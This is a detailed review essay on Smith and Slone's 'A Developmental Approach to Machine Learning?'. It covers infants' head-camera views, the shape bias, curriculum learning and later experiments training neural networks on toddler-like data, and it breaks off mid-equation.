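# Linda B. Smith and Lauren Slone's "A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?"

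## What the paper argues

Linda B. Smith and Lauren K. Slone's *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* is a short theoretical essay about how young children learn to recognize objects and what people who build machine vision systems could learn from this. Smith is a developmental psychologist at Indiana University who has worked on early word learning since the 1980s. Slone, also a psychologist, was in the same department and studied what infants see while they play. *Frontiers in Psychology* published the essay on 5 December 2017 as a "Hypothesis and Theory" article. It reports no new experiment and draws on recordings from small cameras worn on infants' heads and on older research on how children learn the names of things.

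Smith and Slone argue that toddlers recognize objects so well partly because the set of examples they learn from, their training set, has an unusual structure, and that machine learning could benefit from studying that structure. They have in mind convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which were the state of the art in image recognition when the paper was written. A CNN processes images in layers, each building on the features found by the one before.

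### One tractor

Smith and Slone begin with a two-year-old who sees her first tractor, a green John Deere working in a field, and hears its name. From then on, they write, she will recognize red Massey-Fergusons, antique tractors and even ride-on mowers as tractors, but not backhoes or trucks. She has learned a whole category from a single instance, which researchers call one-shot learning. Smith and Slone identify this ability with the shape bias, the tendency to extend an object's name to new things of the same shape, rather than the same color or texture.

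The evidence comes from a simpler task than the tractor example, which is only an illustration. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* (Yee, Jones and Smith, 2012) describes the usual version. An experimenter shows a child a simple made-up object, calls it a "dax", and sets out three more objects. One matches the dax only in shape, another only in color, and the third only in texture. The experimenter then asks the child for the dax. Between 18 and 24 months, children choose the shape match more and more reliably.

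This is easier than the tractor problem because the match is exact, so the child only has to know that shape matters. An antique tractor and a new John Deere have different outlines but share an arrangement of parts. Yee and colleagues therefore tested a second ability, recognizing a hat or a chair from two to four gray blocks in the right positions, and found that it develops before the shape bias. In Smith and Slone's account, the bias emerges once children can recognize familiar things from the arrangement of their main parts.

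Children develop these abilities slowly. At one and a half, they still apply names too broadly or too narrowly, and may fail to recognize a familiar object in a cluttered scene. Smith and Slone concede that the best algorithms of 2017 might outperform a child of that age. The shape bias appears only after a child has slowly learned an initial set of object categories, 50 to 150 by some estimates, and several findings link the bias to this early learning. Its strength is more closely related to the number of nouns a child knows than to the child's age. Late talkers and children with autism do not develop it robustly. When experimenters gave toddlers of 17 to 19 months intensive practice with categories organized by shape, the bias appeared early and the children's everyday vocabularies grew faster.

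Smith favors a two-step explanation. Children first learn categories one at a time, working out what balls have in common, then spoons, then cups. Most early words name solid objects in categories of similar shape, according to *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects*, so after learning enough of them a child can draw the more general lesson that names go with shapes. The child then needs only one example to learn the next category. Other researchers accept that children have this shape bias but explain it differently. *How children generalize novel nouns* describes a division between those who see a bottom-up process and those who think children's early concepts influence it.

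Smith and Slone claim that machine vision in 2017 had no capacity for "learning to learn" and needed extensive training on many examples for each new category. They name the learning machinery and the training data as possible sources of this difference from toddlers. Because toddlers succeed, their learning algorithm must be able to exploit the regularities in what they see, so describing those regularities would reveal something about the algorithm as well as the data.

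### The toddler's training set

Smith and Slone contrast recordings of egocentric views with the static datasets that machine vision models usually learn from. An egocentric view is what is in front of the learner's own eyes, which a head-mounted camera captures fairly well. A static dataset is a fixed collection of separate images that does not depend on what the learner does. The paper names no particular dataset, but one example is ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs on which researchers have trained many CNNs.

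| | Static dataset | Toddler's egocentric view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who frames the image | An adult with a camera | The child's own posture, head, hands and interests |
| How often each thing appears | Roughly evenly, in the contrast Smith and Slone draw | A few things constantly, most things rarely |
| Order of examples | Usually random | Faces early, hands and objects later |
| Link between one view and the next | None; each photograph stands alone | Continuous in time, often with a hand on the object |
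| Response to the learner | None | The view changes with what the child does and has learned |

Framing matters to the argument because a photograph records what looks good to someone whose vision has already matured, which may not resemble the scenes that helped that vision develop. Order matters because the usual way of training a network discards it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the standard procedure updates the network on small batches of examples drawn at random from the whole set. Infants instead get different kinds of visual experience in a developmental order, as their bodies and interests change. Rolling over, reaching, crawling and walking each give the infant views that were not available before.

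Smith and Slone suggest that the skewed distribution, in which a few objects occur very often and most occur rarely, helps a learner who must eventually recognize them all. The few common objects give the infant a manageable first target, and the infant can learn thoroughly how their appearance changes with distance, angle and surroundings. That mastery may then help the child recognize objects seen less often. Smith and Slone say only that this "may be a key step".

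After their first birthday, toddlers also create much of their own data by holding, turning and approaching objects. These self-generated views often contain one large object and little else. Because the views follow one another closely and the hand stays on the object, the child has good evidence that two very different images show the same thing. In a collection of unrelated photographs, only the labels could provide that evidence. In experiments, newly hatched chicks learned about shape from a single slowly moving object. Smith and Slone conclude that long exposure to one object provides information that some algorithm can use, though they do not specify which.

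Smith and Slone insist that for young children "the data are massive", although they concern a few familiar things, such as a mother's face and a sippy cup. This changes what one-shot learning means. The child in the field sees one tractor and hears it named once, but she sees it from many positions as it or she moves, and she has already spent two years looking at things. A CNN given a single photograph of a tractor faces a different problem, so comparing the two by number of examples is unfair to the CNN. Smith and Slone ask, but do not answer, whether seeing this one tractor from many views is itself what leads the child to the general idea of a tractor.

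### Faces before objects

The boldest hypothesis in the essay is that seeing faces early might affect how infants later learn about objects. In the first months, an infant's view is full of close faces. By the first birthday, other people's hands, usually holding something, have largely replaced them. Smith and Slone "strongly suspect" that this order matters because of how layered systems work.

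Human visual cortex, like a CNN, extracts features in stages. All visual input passes through the same lower layers and tunes them, and the higher layers that handle faces, objects or letters use the lower layers' output. Months of seeing close-up faces with both eyes visible should therefore affect the lower layers. The infant later learns about cups and shoes through layers that faces have already tuned. Early experience could prepare an ability that stays hidden until a later task requires it.

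Smith and Slone support the idea with long-delayed effects of early vision. For example, people who had cataracts removed in early infancy still show a deficit in face perception as adults. But this evidence concerns only faces, and Smith and Slone acknowledge that seeing faces early may matter only for face perception. Their examples of transfer between domains are weaker. Toddlers' shape bias predicts how well they later learn letters, for instance, but that correlation could have many causes. The hypothesis also leaves open whether earlier learning helps or hinders later learning, since features reused from an earlier task can do either. Smith and Slone concede that nobody yet understood well how ordered training sets affect layered learners. Someone could settle part of the question by training a network on faces and then objects, and comparing it with copies trained on the same images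 in other orders.

### What machine learners should try

The first proposal is to train models on examples in the order that developing infants encounter them. Curriculum learning already trained models on examples in a chosen order instead of a random one, but Smith and Slone complain that its practitioners had "not worried much" about the order infants get. The proposal has some practical appeal because an infant's growing body supplies a ready-made curriculum. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), curriculum learning stayed unpopular in AI largely because well-sorted curricula are hard to find.

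It is unclear whether the order in which a child learns is also a good order for a machine. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) reports a method that orders text for small language models by each example's estimated influence on training. It beat random order by as much as 12 percentage points. Hand-made curricula typically move from child-directed speech to harder text, but here the mix of sources hardly changed over time. The paper concludes that the gain may come more from the dynamics of training than from any likeness to development, so an order can help a network without resembling a child's.

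Smith and Slone also want to teach a machine a lot about a few things before teaching it a little about many, and to let the learner's current state determine what data it gets. They point to researchers who, in 2017, were already training networks to direct their own attention, so that the selection of data changed with learning, and to others who were using curiosity to move a learner on to new problems. They argue that a toddler similarly shapes her own input by acting, since what she sees next depends on what she does now, which depends on what she has learned. They suggest that this input "may be optimal" for her current state but offer no measurement to show that it is.

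Finally, Smith and Slone call for psychology experiments on networks, in which the experimenter controls both the training set and the algorithm. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had already begun such work at the AI company DeepMind, in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*. They took Inception, a CNN already trained on ImageNet, and tested it on a version of the dax task, using photographs Smith supplied of objects from shape-bias experiments at Indiana. Each trial had a probe image, a second image that matched it in shape and a third that matched it in color. The researchers used the network's internal features to measure which of the two was closer to the probe. The shape match was closer in 68 percent of trials, and in 97 percent with a second set of everyday objects collected from the web. They then compared fifteen copies of Inception that differed only in their random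 starting weights. The copies classified ImageNet almost equally well, but the strength of their shape bias varied, and within a single copy it rose and fell during training.

Ritter and colleagues' result was awkward for Smith and Slone's claim that machines had not matched the two-year-old, and they cited it there with a "but see". Inception had learned to prefer shape over color from a static dataset, without hands or a developmental order. Its features also picked the right label 87.6 percent of the time in a one-shot test on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that every category needs many examples. The comparison is limited, though, because Ritter and colleagues tested shape against color but not texture, and the network had already had extensive labeled training before the test. They also varied the starting weights and the type of model but never the training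 set, so the experiment cannot show which properties of the data produce a shape bias. Smith and Slone's proposal adds that variation.

### The charge of cheating

Smith and Slone raise the objection to their own program that machine learning had progressed enormously without any developmental staging, and that a machine that needs no tutoring is arguably more powerful. They also recall that critics once attacked ordered training sets in models of language as cheating.

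David Rumelhart and James McClelland described the model in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1985). (McClelland later edited Smith and Slone's essay for the journal.) Their network learned to turn verb stems into past tenses without explicit rules, and like a child it went through a phase of errors such as "bringed". Three years later Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, traced that phase to the training schedule. Rumelhart and McClelland had started the network on ten common verbs, eight irregular, and had then added 410 more, most of them regular. The errors began exactly when they added the second batch, which raised the share of regular verbs from 20 to 80 percent. Pinker and Prince found no such jump in records of children's speech, where about half the verbs the children used were regular at every stage.

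They objected to training a network in an order that children do not experience. They wrote that showing that a network mimics children in some contrived environment "tells us nothing about the psychology of the child". By that standard, Smith and Slone have a stronger case than Rumelhart and McClelland did, because head cameras let them measure the order of a child's experience instead of guessing at it.

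Smith and Slone's own reply is a single sentence saying that the criticized idea is the developmentally right one. For support they cite *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993) by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, which made "starting small" a slogan. Elman trained a network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language with nested relative clauses. The network failed when it was given the full language at once. He then trained a network in five phases, beginning with 10,000 simple sentences and replacing a quarter of them with complex ones at each step. This network learned the whole grammar and could handle new sentences. Elman argued that the simple sentences taught the network basic distinctions, such as noun and verb or singular and plural, and that learning these distinctions early kept it away from the many false solutions that the full language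 allows.

Elman's work supports the paper less than the citation suggests. He thought staged input was a poor model of childhood, because children hear every kind of adult sentence from the start while they themselves mature. So he ran a second simulation in which the network received the full language throughout, but he wiped its memory after every three or four words at first and then at longer intervals. This worked as well as the first simulation. He also described tasks on which starting small can prevent learning. A network that must learn "one or the other but not both" needs examples of "both" from the beginning. If the trainer withholds them, the network typically learns plain "or" and cannot correct the error later.

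The idea of staged input may suit vision better than grammar. A baby hears complicated sentences long before she can use them, but a baby who cannot sit steadily or turn a toy over does not get the same views as a toddler. Her developing body determines what input she gets at each stage, much as a growing memory does in Elman's second simulation.

Smith and Slone do not mention that researchers were disputing well before 2017 whether starting small works even for language. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut, in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, reported that networks did not need simplified input and that holding back complex examples often impeded them. They later failed to reproduce Elman's effect in simulations with his architecture and settings. Poletiek, Conway and colleagues (2018), in *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?*, judged the evidence "far from conclusive"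 and then ran new experiments in which people learned artificial grammars. Starting small helped them, most of all when the material grew in structural complexity and not just in length. The benefit of an ordered training set seems to depend on the task and on what the examples are ordered by, so a developmental order has to be justified in each case.

Calling the order "developmentally right" also doesn't explain to an engineer what benefit it brings. Smith and Slone concede at the end of the essay that there is "no guarantee" that their ideas will produce algorithms able to win current competitions, but they think it certain that the effort would yield new principles of learning. Their evidence doesn't support that much confidence, although a failed attempt to build such a learner could still teach psychologists something about children.

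### From a difference to a cause

Head cameras can show that infants' data differ from a static dataset, but not that this difference gives two-year-olds their ability. Smith and Slone infer from toddlers' success that toddlers' algorithms must be able to exploit the regularities in their experience, but a learner may cope with a skewed training set without benefiting from the skew. A child who saw a more even mix of objects might do just as well. Much else also changes in the second year, including memory, motor control and the number of words the child knows. The best causal evidence in the essay comes from training studies that brought on the shape bias early, but these studies tested practice with named categories during play, not the skew or developmental order of everyday vision. Separating these explanations requires changing the training set while holding the learner fixed, which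 is routine with a network but mostly impossible or unethical with infants.

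## What infants see and do: the observations behind the argument

Smith and Slone's account of what infants see comes mostly from recordings that Smith and her colleagues made with families in Monroe County, Indiana, where their university is. Parents put a hat with a 22-gram camera on their baby and record a few hours of ordinary waking life. Researchers then take one frame from every five seconds of video and have people code what is in it.

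### From faces to hands

*The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life* (Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith, 2015) used this method with 22 infants aged 1 to 11 months. The youngest infants had faces in view for nearly 15 minutes of each recorded hour, and the oldest for about 5 minutes. (Smith and Slone give slightly higher figures, more than 15 minutes and about 6.) The youngest also saw faces closer up, mostly within two feet, which is near enough for a newborn to make out the iris of an eye despite poor eyesight. At every age, more than half of the faces showed both eyes.

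Jayaraman and colleagues also estimated that by three months an infant has been awake for about 800 hours and has had a face in view for about 210 of them. By eleven months the totals are about 3,100 and 620. About two-thirds of the face time in those eleven months therefore comes after the third month, when the infant is also seeing plenty of other things. The developmental order is a change in the proportions of what infants see, so a network trained only on faces and then only on objects would go through a much sharper change than any infant does.

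Older infants see fewer faces, but they don't have fewer people around them or see people less often. Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2017) found this in *Why are Faces Denser in the Visual Experiences of Younger Than Older Infants?*, where they tested whether very young babies see more faces because they need constant care, which puts people in front of them. Parents of 84 infants noted every half hour how many people were in the room, and the number did not fall with age. In camera images from 36 children up to two years old, some part of another person was in view for about 24 minutes of each hour, whatever the child's age. Faces appeared in 23 percent of images for the seven youngest children and 9 percent for the seven oldest.

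Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith (2016), in *From faces to hands*, analyzed 143 hours of video from 34 children between one month and two years old. They found that faces were frequent in the younger children's views and that hands took their place in the older children's. Smith and Slone report that over 85 percent of the images with hands show them touching an object. Fausey and colleagues found that hands were mostly touching objects at all ages, so how often children see hands changes more than what the hands are doing.

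These three papers are not fully independent because they share many participants. Of the 36 children in the 2017 camera study, 22 had taken part in the 2015 study and 34 in the one by Fausey and colleagues. A separate study, *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime* (2026), used automated face detection on recordings of 29 children aged 2 to 30 months at play. Faces in the middle of the view again declined steeply in early infancy, but became modestly more common after the first year. The early decline seems well supported, but the later trend may depend on what the child is doing during recording.

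### A few things, most of the time

According to Smith and Slone, the distribution of faces infants see is skewed, with three people accounting for about 80 percent of all the faces an infant sees in the first year. The infants in the 2015 study saw eight different people on average, and the three they saw most made up a higher share of faces for the youngest infants than for older ones.

The main source on objects is Clerkin, Hart and colleagues (2017), *Real-world visual statistics and infants’ first-learned object names*. They took recordings from eight infants aged 8½ to 10½ months and selected 147 mealtimes, broadly defined to include cooking, cleaning up and other people's snacks. This gave 5,775 images. Four adults each named up to five objects in every image. They named 745 kinds of object, but just seven kinds made up 33 percent of everything they reported. More than three-quarters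 of the kinds appeared in 25 images or fewer. Tables, shirts, chairs, bowls and cups were among the most common.

Each scene was cluttered, with a median of eight kinds of object, so the skew appears only across many meals. Clerkin and colleagues argue that this makes the skew useful. An infant who hears "cup" at a crowded table has many things to choose from, but only a few are very familiar.

Clerkin and colleagues note, however, that earlier researchers had found the same kind of skewed distribution in large databases of natural scenes, which consist of photographs taken by adults. Smith and Slone's contrast therefore holds best against collections whose makers deliberately gathered many examples of every category. Infants' views are still distinctive in which things are common and where they are seen from.

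The mealtime observations covered only eight infants. *Quantifying infants’ everyday experiences with objects in a large corpus* (Yang, Sepuri and colleagues, 2025) examined 868 hours of home video from 31 children aged 5 to 36 months. The researchers used an object detector instead of human coders to search more than three million frames for things that young children commonly learn to name. They found the same skew, with chairs and toys in view very often and vitamins and penguins hardly ever. The pattern held separately for small objects, large objects, and people and animals. In a check of 100 frames, the detector found about 81 percent of the objects present, and about 71 percent of its detections were right. Errors on that scale could change the order of the rare categories but are unlikely to have produced the skew.

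Yang and colleagues attribute much of the variability to differences between children's homes, but they don't quantify how much homes differ. It remains unclear whether the same few objects are the most common in every home or whether they vary from home to home. Each child's distribution could be strongly skewed in either case, because pooling homes with different common objects flattens the overall distribution.

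It is less clear whether frequently seeing an object helps a child learn its name. In the mealtime study, the most common objects all had names that children typically learn first, and Yang and colleagues found a similar relationship. But when Yang and colleagues accounted for how often children hear each word and how concrete it is, how often children see the object added no predictive power, so children may learn "cup" early because people say it a lot.

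In *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, Clerkin and Smith (2022) studied 40 common object categories across 87 mealtimes from 14 infants. On average, the object was in view at some point in 45 percent of the meals, but someone said its name in only 7 percent. They propose that an infant forms a durable memory of an object by seeing it many times without hearing its name, and can then learn the name after hearing it a few times. The counts fit this proposal but don't show whether infants learn that way.

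### The views toddlers make

Infants under a year can grab objects, but they cannot sit steadily enough to play for long or turn an object over with much skill, and they often prefer to put it in their mouths. Much of what they see is therefore a cluttered room from a distance. Toddlers see single objects up close because their arms are short and they lean in to look.

Smith and Slone cited a study of such play that was then under review. Slone, Smith and Chen Yu published it two years later as *Self‐generated variability in object images predicts vocabulary growth* (2019). They gave 22 infants aged 15 months six unfamiliar objects to play with alongside a parent for about six minutes. The infants wore eye trackers, so the researchers knew which object each child was looking at.

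For every frame, the researchers computed the object's "mask orientation". The mask is the set of pixels the object occupies in the image, and its orientation is the angle of its longest axis. A spoon held level has a mask orientation of 0 degrees, and tilting it changes the angle. Covering half of it with a hand also changes the angle, because the mask includes only the visible pixels. The researchers sorted the angles into twelve bins of 15 degrees and calculated the entropy of the distribution, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of frames in each bin. H ranges from 0, when every frame falls in one bin, to about 3.58, when the frames are spread evenly across all twelve. The infants scored between 2.57 and 3.53 while handling the objects.

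Infants with higher scores learned more object names over the next six months, according to their parents. The standardized coefficient was 0.46 and the adjusted R² was 0.17, so the measure accounted for roughly a sixth of the differences in vocabulary growth. An infant who scored one standard deviation above average gained about 19 more object names than an average infant, who gained 83. The relationship held when the researchers controlled for how long the infants looked at and handled the objects and how large the objects appeared.

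Variability when infants looked without touching did not significantly predict vocabulary growth, nor did the variability that parents produced. Slone and colleagues take this as a sign that the infant's own handling matters, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that. Variability with touching and variability without it were strongly correlated across infants (0.81). The estimate without touching was 57 extra words per unit of entropy, with a confidence interval from −81 to 196, which includes the estimate of 83 with touching.

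Smith and Slone wrote of this study that "greater variability led to better learning", a stronger claim than a correlation supports. The published paper is more careful, allowing that more advanced babies might both handle objects in more informative ways and, for separate reasons, learn more words.

Toddlers' views are also selective. Pereira, Endejan and Smith (2026), in *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers’ Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception*, recorded 90 children aged 12 to 38 months as they explored four simple, symmetrical objects one at a time. For each of 3,664 images, a coder rotated a computer model of the object until it matched what the child saw. The object's longest axis was within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the line of sight, so the child saw nearly its full length, in 37 percent of the images, compared with 17 percent of randomly chosen views. The children also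 tended to hold the long axis level or upright. Ease of holding probably does not fully explain these preferences, since Smith and Slone describe earlier work in which similar preferences grew stronger when the objects were inside transparent spheres, which made every view equally easy to hold.

Pereira and colleagues think these views could help a child discover an object's three-dimensional shape, because the object's long axis is then also the longest line in the image. But the directions of the two lines agreed almost as well in random views (a correlation of 0.90) as in the toddlers' own (0.92). In the toddlers' views, the axis looked longer and was more often level or upright than in random views, which makes it easier to see. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown any benefit for learning.

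Their result is also a little hard to reconcile with the vocabulary result. A child who holds a toy level and rolls it around its long axis sees many of its sides, but the toy's mask orientation barely changes. "Varied views" can mean a wide spread of angles or an orderly sequence of the object's sides, and anyone building a training set would have to decide which to copy.

### Cataracts and chicks

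Smith and Slone also draw on cases of babies born with cataracts, which cloud the lens and deprive the babies of normal visual input. Surgeons removed the cataracts at two to six months, and the children caught up on many measures, including sharpness of vision. As adults, they still had a deficit in configural face processing, the ability to tell faces apart by the overall arrangement of their features instead of by single features. This ability does not begin to develop until the age of about five to seven, years after the surgery.

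The psychologist Daphne Maurer and her colleagues called this a sleeper effect and hypothesized that early visual experience establishes or preserves the brain circuits needed for later face processing. Smith and Slone conjecture that the missing experience is the close, full-face views of the first months. They add that later experience never replaces these views, because older babies behave differently and no longer have caregivers' faces so constantly in front of them.

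That last step goes beyond the evidence. Cataracts deprive a baby of everything she would normally see, so the deficit cannot show that she needed faces in particular. Jayaraman and colleagues (2017) also suggest that the amount and kind of face experience might matter, rather than how early it comes. If babies treated for cataracts don't get the close-up faces later either, their cases cannot show whether the deficit comes from missing those faces early or from missing them altogether.

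The work on chicks is closer to a true experiment because the researchers controlled what the animals saw. Smith and Slone recount that Justin Wood and his colleagues raised newly hatched chicks in tightly controlled surroundings and showed them single objects that moved and rotated. Chicks that had seen one object could recognize it from new angles, and their learning extended to objects they had never seen. The chicks learned this way only when the views changed slowly and smoothly, as views of a real object do.

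Chick and human brains are very different, so Smith and Slone do not offer chicks as a model of human vision. They draw a narrower conclusion about how much information one object can provide. That conclusion is reasonable, but it leaves open how far a chick's brain is prepared at hatching to use that information. The link to toddlers is a conjecture. They say that nobody had properly compared toddlers' views with the chicks' requirements, but they see "every reason to believe" that toddlers' views would meet them. Physical objects do move continuously, but toddlers don't always move them slowly, for example when they bang a toy on a table.

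### The limits of the recordings

The recordings can't separate cause from correlation, and they also have limits as descriptions of what infants see. The head camera model in the early Indiana studies covered 69 degrees horizontally and about 41 degrees vertically, while an infant's visual field measures about 90 degrees each way. Yang and colleagues, who used a camera with a much taller view, point out that the older ones could miss the objects infants were handling. The camera's direction is less of a problem, because infants usually bring head and eyes into line within half a second. Pereira and colleagues also cite eye-tracking work in which 80 percent of young children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the image's center. But something can be in view without getting much attention. *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science* cites eye-tracking studies, typically of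 short sessions with a parent, in which only 2 to 12 percent of children's visual attention went to faces.

The samples are small and homogeneous. The 22 infants in the 2015 study came from middle-class families in one county, and none regularly attended a daycare center. Their parents decided when to record, and 84 percent of the recording took place at home. More time outside the home would probably have added unfamiliar faces, especially for the older infants.

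In *Comparing early face experiences across two communities*, Colwell and Smith (2026) compared 44 infants, aged 1 to 12 months, from a US town and a densely populated fishing village in India. The American infants saw more faces overall, while the Indian infants saw more different people. In both places, a few people accounted for most of the faces infants saw, and faces became rarer and more distant over the first year. They presented these results as a conference poster, which covers faces but not hands or objects.

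## What happened when networks were trained on infant-like data

Several teams have trained networks to test Smith and Slone's ideas about self-generated views, developmental order and skew. Smith co-wrote many of these studies, and most of them use recordings that she or her colleagues made, so they are not fully independent of one another.

### Toddlers' views and their parents'

In *An Egocentric Perspective on Active Vision and Visual Object Learning in Toddlers*, Bambach, Crandall and colleagues (2017) compared what toddlers and parents see in the same room. Ten toddlers, just under two years old on average, played with a parent and 24 toys while both wore head cameras. The researchers trained CNNs to name the toys, using 957 frames from the toddlers' cameras and 957 from the parents'. Each training example paired a whole cluttered frame, usually with about ten toys in it, with the name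 of just one toy. The test images were clean close-up photographs of the same toys.

When the researchers labeled only the largest toy in each frame, accuracy reached 36 percent for networks trained on toddlers' views and 13 percent for those trained on parents' views. Guessing would give about 4 percent. The largest toy filled 15.6 percent of a toddler's view on average but only 7.1 percent of a parent's, and the researchers think this size difference was the main reason for the gap. Accuracy dropped sharply when they labeled the second-largest toy instead, because a bigger toy with a different name was then always in view.

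Bambach, Crandall and colleagues (2018), in *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning*, ran a larger comparison with 26 pairs, using eye trackers so they could crop each frame around the point where the person was looking. Toddlers' views again trained better networks, whatever the size of the crop. The researchers then split 10,000 of the toddlers' frames by the size of the toy, and networks trained on the half with larger toys did better. They also compared three training sets of equal size: images that were as alike as possible, images that were as different as possible, and a random sample that kept the toddlers' own mixture. Networks trained on the toddlers' mixture did best, followed by those trained on the varied images.

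The public NIPS reviews of *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (2018) identify some weaknesses. One referee objected that the researchers had used the test photographs to decide when to stop training. That inflates the scores, though it should inflate them for parents' views as well. Two referees asked how large the toys were in the test photographs. They filled about 75 percent of the image, compared with about 13 percent in the toddlers' views. Toddlers' views were therefore closer to the test than parents' views were, and a test with small, distant toys might have narrowed the gap between the two. A referee also asked for a comparison with toy size held equal, to see whether variety helps on its own, and another was still dissatisfied on this point after the researchers replied.

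Tsutsui, Zhi and colleagues (2019), in *Active Object Manipulation Facilitates Visual Object Learning*, tested whether the child's own hands matter, which comparing toddlers with parents cannot show. They sorted the toddlers' frames from the same 26 pairs by who was holding the toy, then gave a simple classifier between one and fifty images of each toy. Accuracy was about the same whether the child or the parent held the toy, and significantly lower when nobody did. Part of that drop is probably because toys looked smaller when nobody held them.

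These results suggest that it helps if someone is holding the object, even if that person isn't the learner. That fits poorly with Slone and colleagues' suggestion that the infant's own handling is what matters. However, a child who turns a toy also feels how it moves, and a network trained on the pictures doesn't get that information.

Tsutsui, Crandall and Yu (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, tried to recreate the toddlers' mixture of similar and varied images. With 25 images per toy, networks trained only on varied images reached about 52 percent accuracy, and those trained only on similar images reached about 32 percent. Mixtures did better than either. With 100 or 200 images per toy, a set that was three-quarters similar and one-quarter varied worked as well as the toddlers' data. With 25 or 50 images per toy, no mixture worked as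 well, so the toddlers' data must have some other useful property that the researchers had not identified.

They also trained networks on ordinary photographs from twelve categories in the COCO dataset and tested them on images of three-dimensional computer models. Networks trained on the best mixture of similar and varied photographs did better than networks trained on a random sample. This is useful to engineers because they can select photographs this way without recording a child.

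### Learning from neighboring moments

The networks in all these toy-play experiments had already trained on ImageNet, so they did not learn from toddlers' views alone. They also needed a label for every image. In *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch with self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. They used recordings of 38 toddlers and their parents playing with 24 toys for about 15 minutes.

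Their training objective rests on the idea that the objects in front of a person change more slowly than the image does. When a child turns a toy car, nearly every pixel changes, but it is still the same car. The network turns each frame into a list of numbers, its representation, and training makes the representations of frames close in time more similar. One of the two methods they used, SimCLR-TT, also pushes apart the representations of unrelated frames. For a frame *a* and its partner *b* from a nearby moment, the standard SimCLR loss is

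−log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(a, k)/τ) ],

where s measures how similar two representations are, k runs over *b* and the other frames in the current training batch, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is small when *a* resembles *b* and little else. This is a plausible candidate for the algorithm that Smith and Slone left unspecified.

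Yu and colleagues then froze the network and trained a simple classifier to name the toys from the network's representations. They compared real gaze with two simulations, one in which the eyes always pointed at the center of the camera's view and another in which they jumped around at random.

| Where the crop was centered | Accuracy, 14-degree crop | Accuracy, largest crop |
| --- | --- | --- |
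| Toddler's gaze | 0.863 | 0.805 |
| Adult's gaze | 0.851 | 0.791 |
| Center of toddler's view | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Random points in toddler's view | 0.736 | 0.589 |

Toddlers' gaze was much better than random gaze, but cropping the center of the view gave most of the benefit. Pointing the head toward a toy seems to matter more than finer eye movements. The difference between toddlers and adults in the table is within the variation between training runs, so it doesn't mean much.

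The evidence for a toddler advantage is better when the network links frames that are further apart in time. Yu and colleagues varied the longest interval between linked frames from a thirtieth of a second to three seconds. Toddlers' recordings gave the best results at 1.5 seconds, while any increase made the results worse for adults' recordings. This is probably because an adult's gaze has often moved to another toy by the later frame, so the network learns to treat two different toys as alike. In the recordings that Bambach and colleagues used in 2018, an average look at a toy lasted 1.86 seconds for toddlers and 1.40 seconds for parents. However, the adults in both studies were playing with a toddler and might look at things for longer when alone.

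The test frames came from eight pairs whose recordings the network had not trained on, but they showed the same 24 toys. The experiment therefore measured whether a network could recognize particular objects from new views, not whether it could recognize a new toy car as a car. Training on a single toddler's recording worked almost as well as training on all of them. That is impressive for a few minutes of video, but less surprising given that the network had only 24 objects to tell apart.

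The networks in these experiments also learned from finished recordings, so unlike a toddler's learning, theirs could not change what they saw next.

### Youngest first

Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues (*Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, 2023) tested Smith and Slone's proposal to train models in developmental order. They used head-camera recordings from infants aged 2 to 4, 6 to 8 and 10 to 12 months, about 40 hours per age group. Their main model learned by filling in hidden parts of short video clips. One version trained on recordings from the youngest infants to the oldest, and another trained on them in the reverse order. Other versions trained on a random mixture of ages or on recordings from adults.

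The researchers then tested how well a simple classifier could use each model's features to recognize actions in YouTube videos, actions with everyday objects, and how a toy was moving. Models trained in developmental order did best, and those trained in reverse order did worst. Both had trained on the same recordings, so the difference came from the order. After only the first stage, a model trained on the youngest infants' recordings was already well ahead of the others.

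To find out why, the researchers made the age groups more alike. They replaced clips with single frames, which removed differences in how fast the scene changed. They also evened out visual complexity by selecting frames in which about 6 percent of the pixels lay on an edge. Both changes greatly reduced the gap between developmental and reverse order. Developmental order helped, then, mostly because young infants' views are simple and change slowly.

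This weakens the case for Smith and Slone's boldest hypothesis, that early faces prepare the visual system for objects. Faces are only one source of slow, simple views. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby*, a web page about this research, describes the earliest scenes as often dominated by "faces, ceilings, and other large stable structures", and ceilings might prepare the visual system just as well. But Sheybani and colleagues did not remove the faces from the recordings or test face recognition, so faces could still have an effect of their own.

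Developmental order mattered less as the researchers trained the models for longer, so it may offer little to an engineer who can keep training. Sheybani and colleagues note that two earlier studies of curricula also found that order mattered less with longer training, and that researchers still debate how much curricula help in standard supervised training, where a network can go over a fixed collection of labeled images many times. They cite more favorable results for self-supervised models that learn from a continuing stream of data, which is closer to an infant's situation. Developmental order also helped less with two other self-supervised methods, which take single images instead of clips.

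There is also a theoretical reason to expect the right order to speed up learning. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, another paper that Smith co-wrote, analyzed a teacher who picks each example after checking the learner's current state. The learner is a simple linear model with parameters w, and the teacher knows the correct parameters, w\*. Suppose the learner takes a step of size η against the gradient g of its error on one example. Its squared distance from w\* then changes by

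η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨w − w\*, g⟩.

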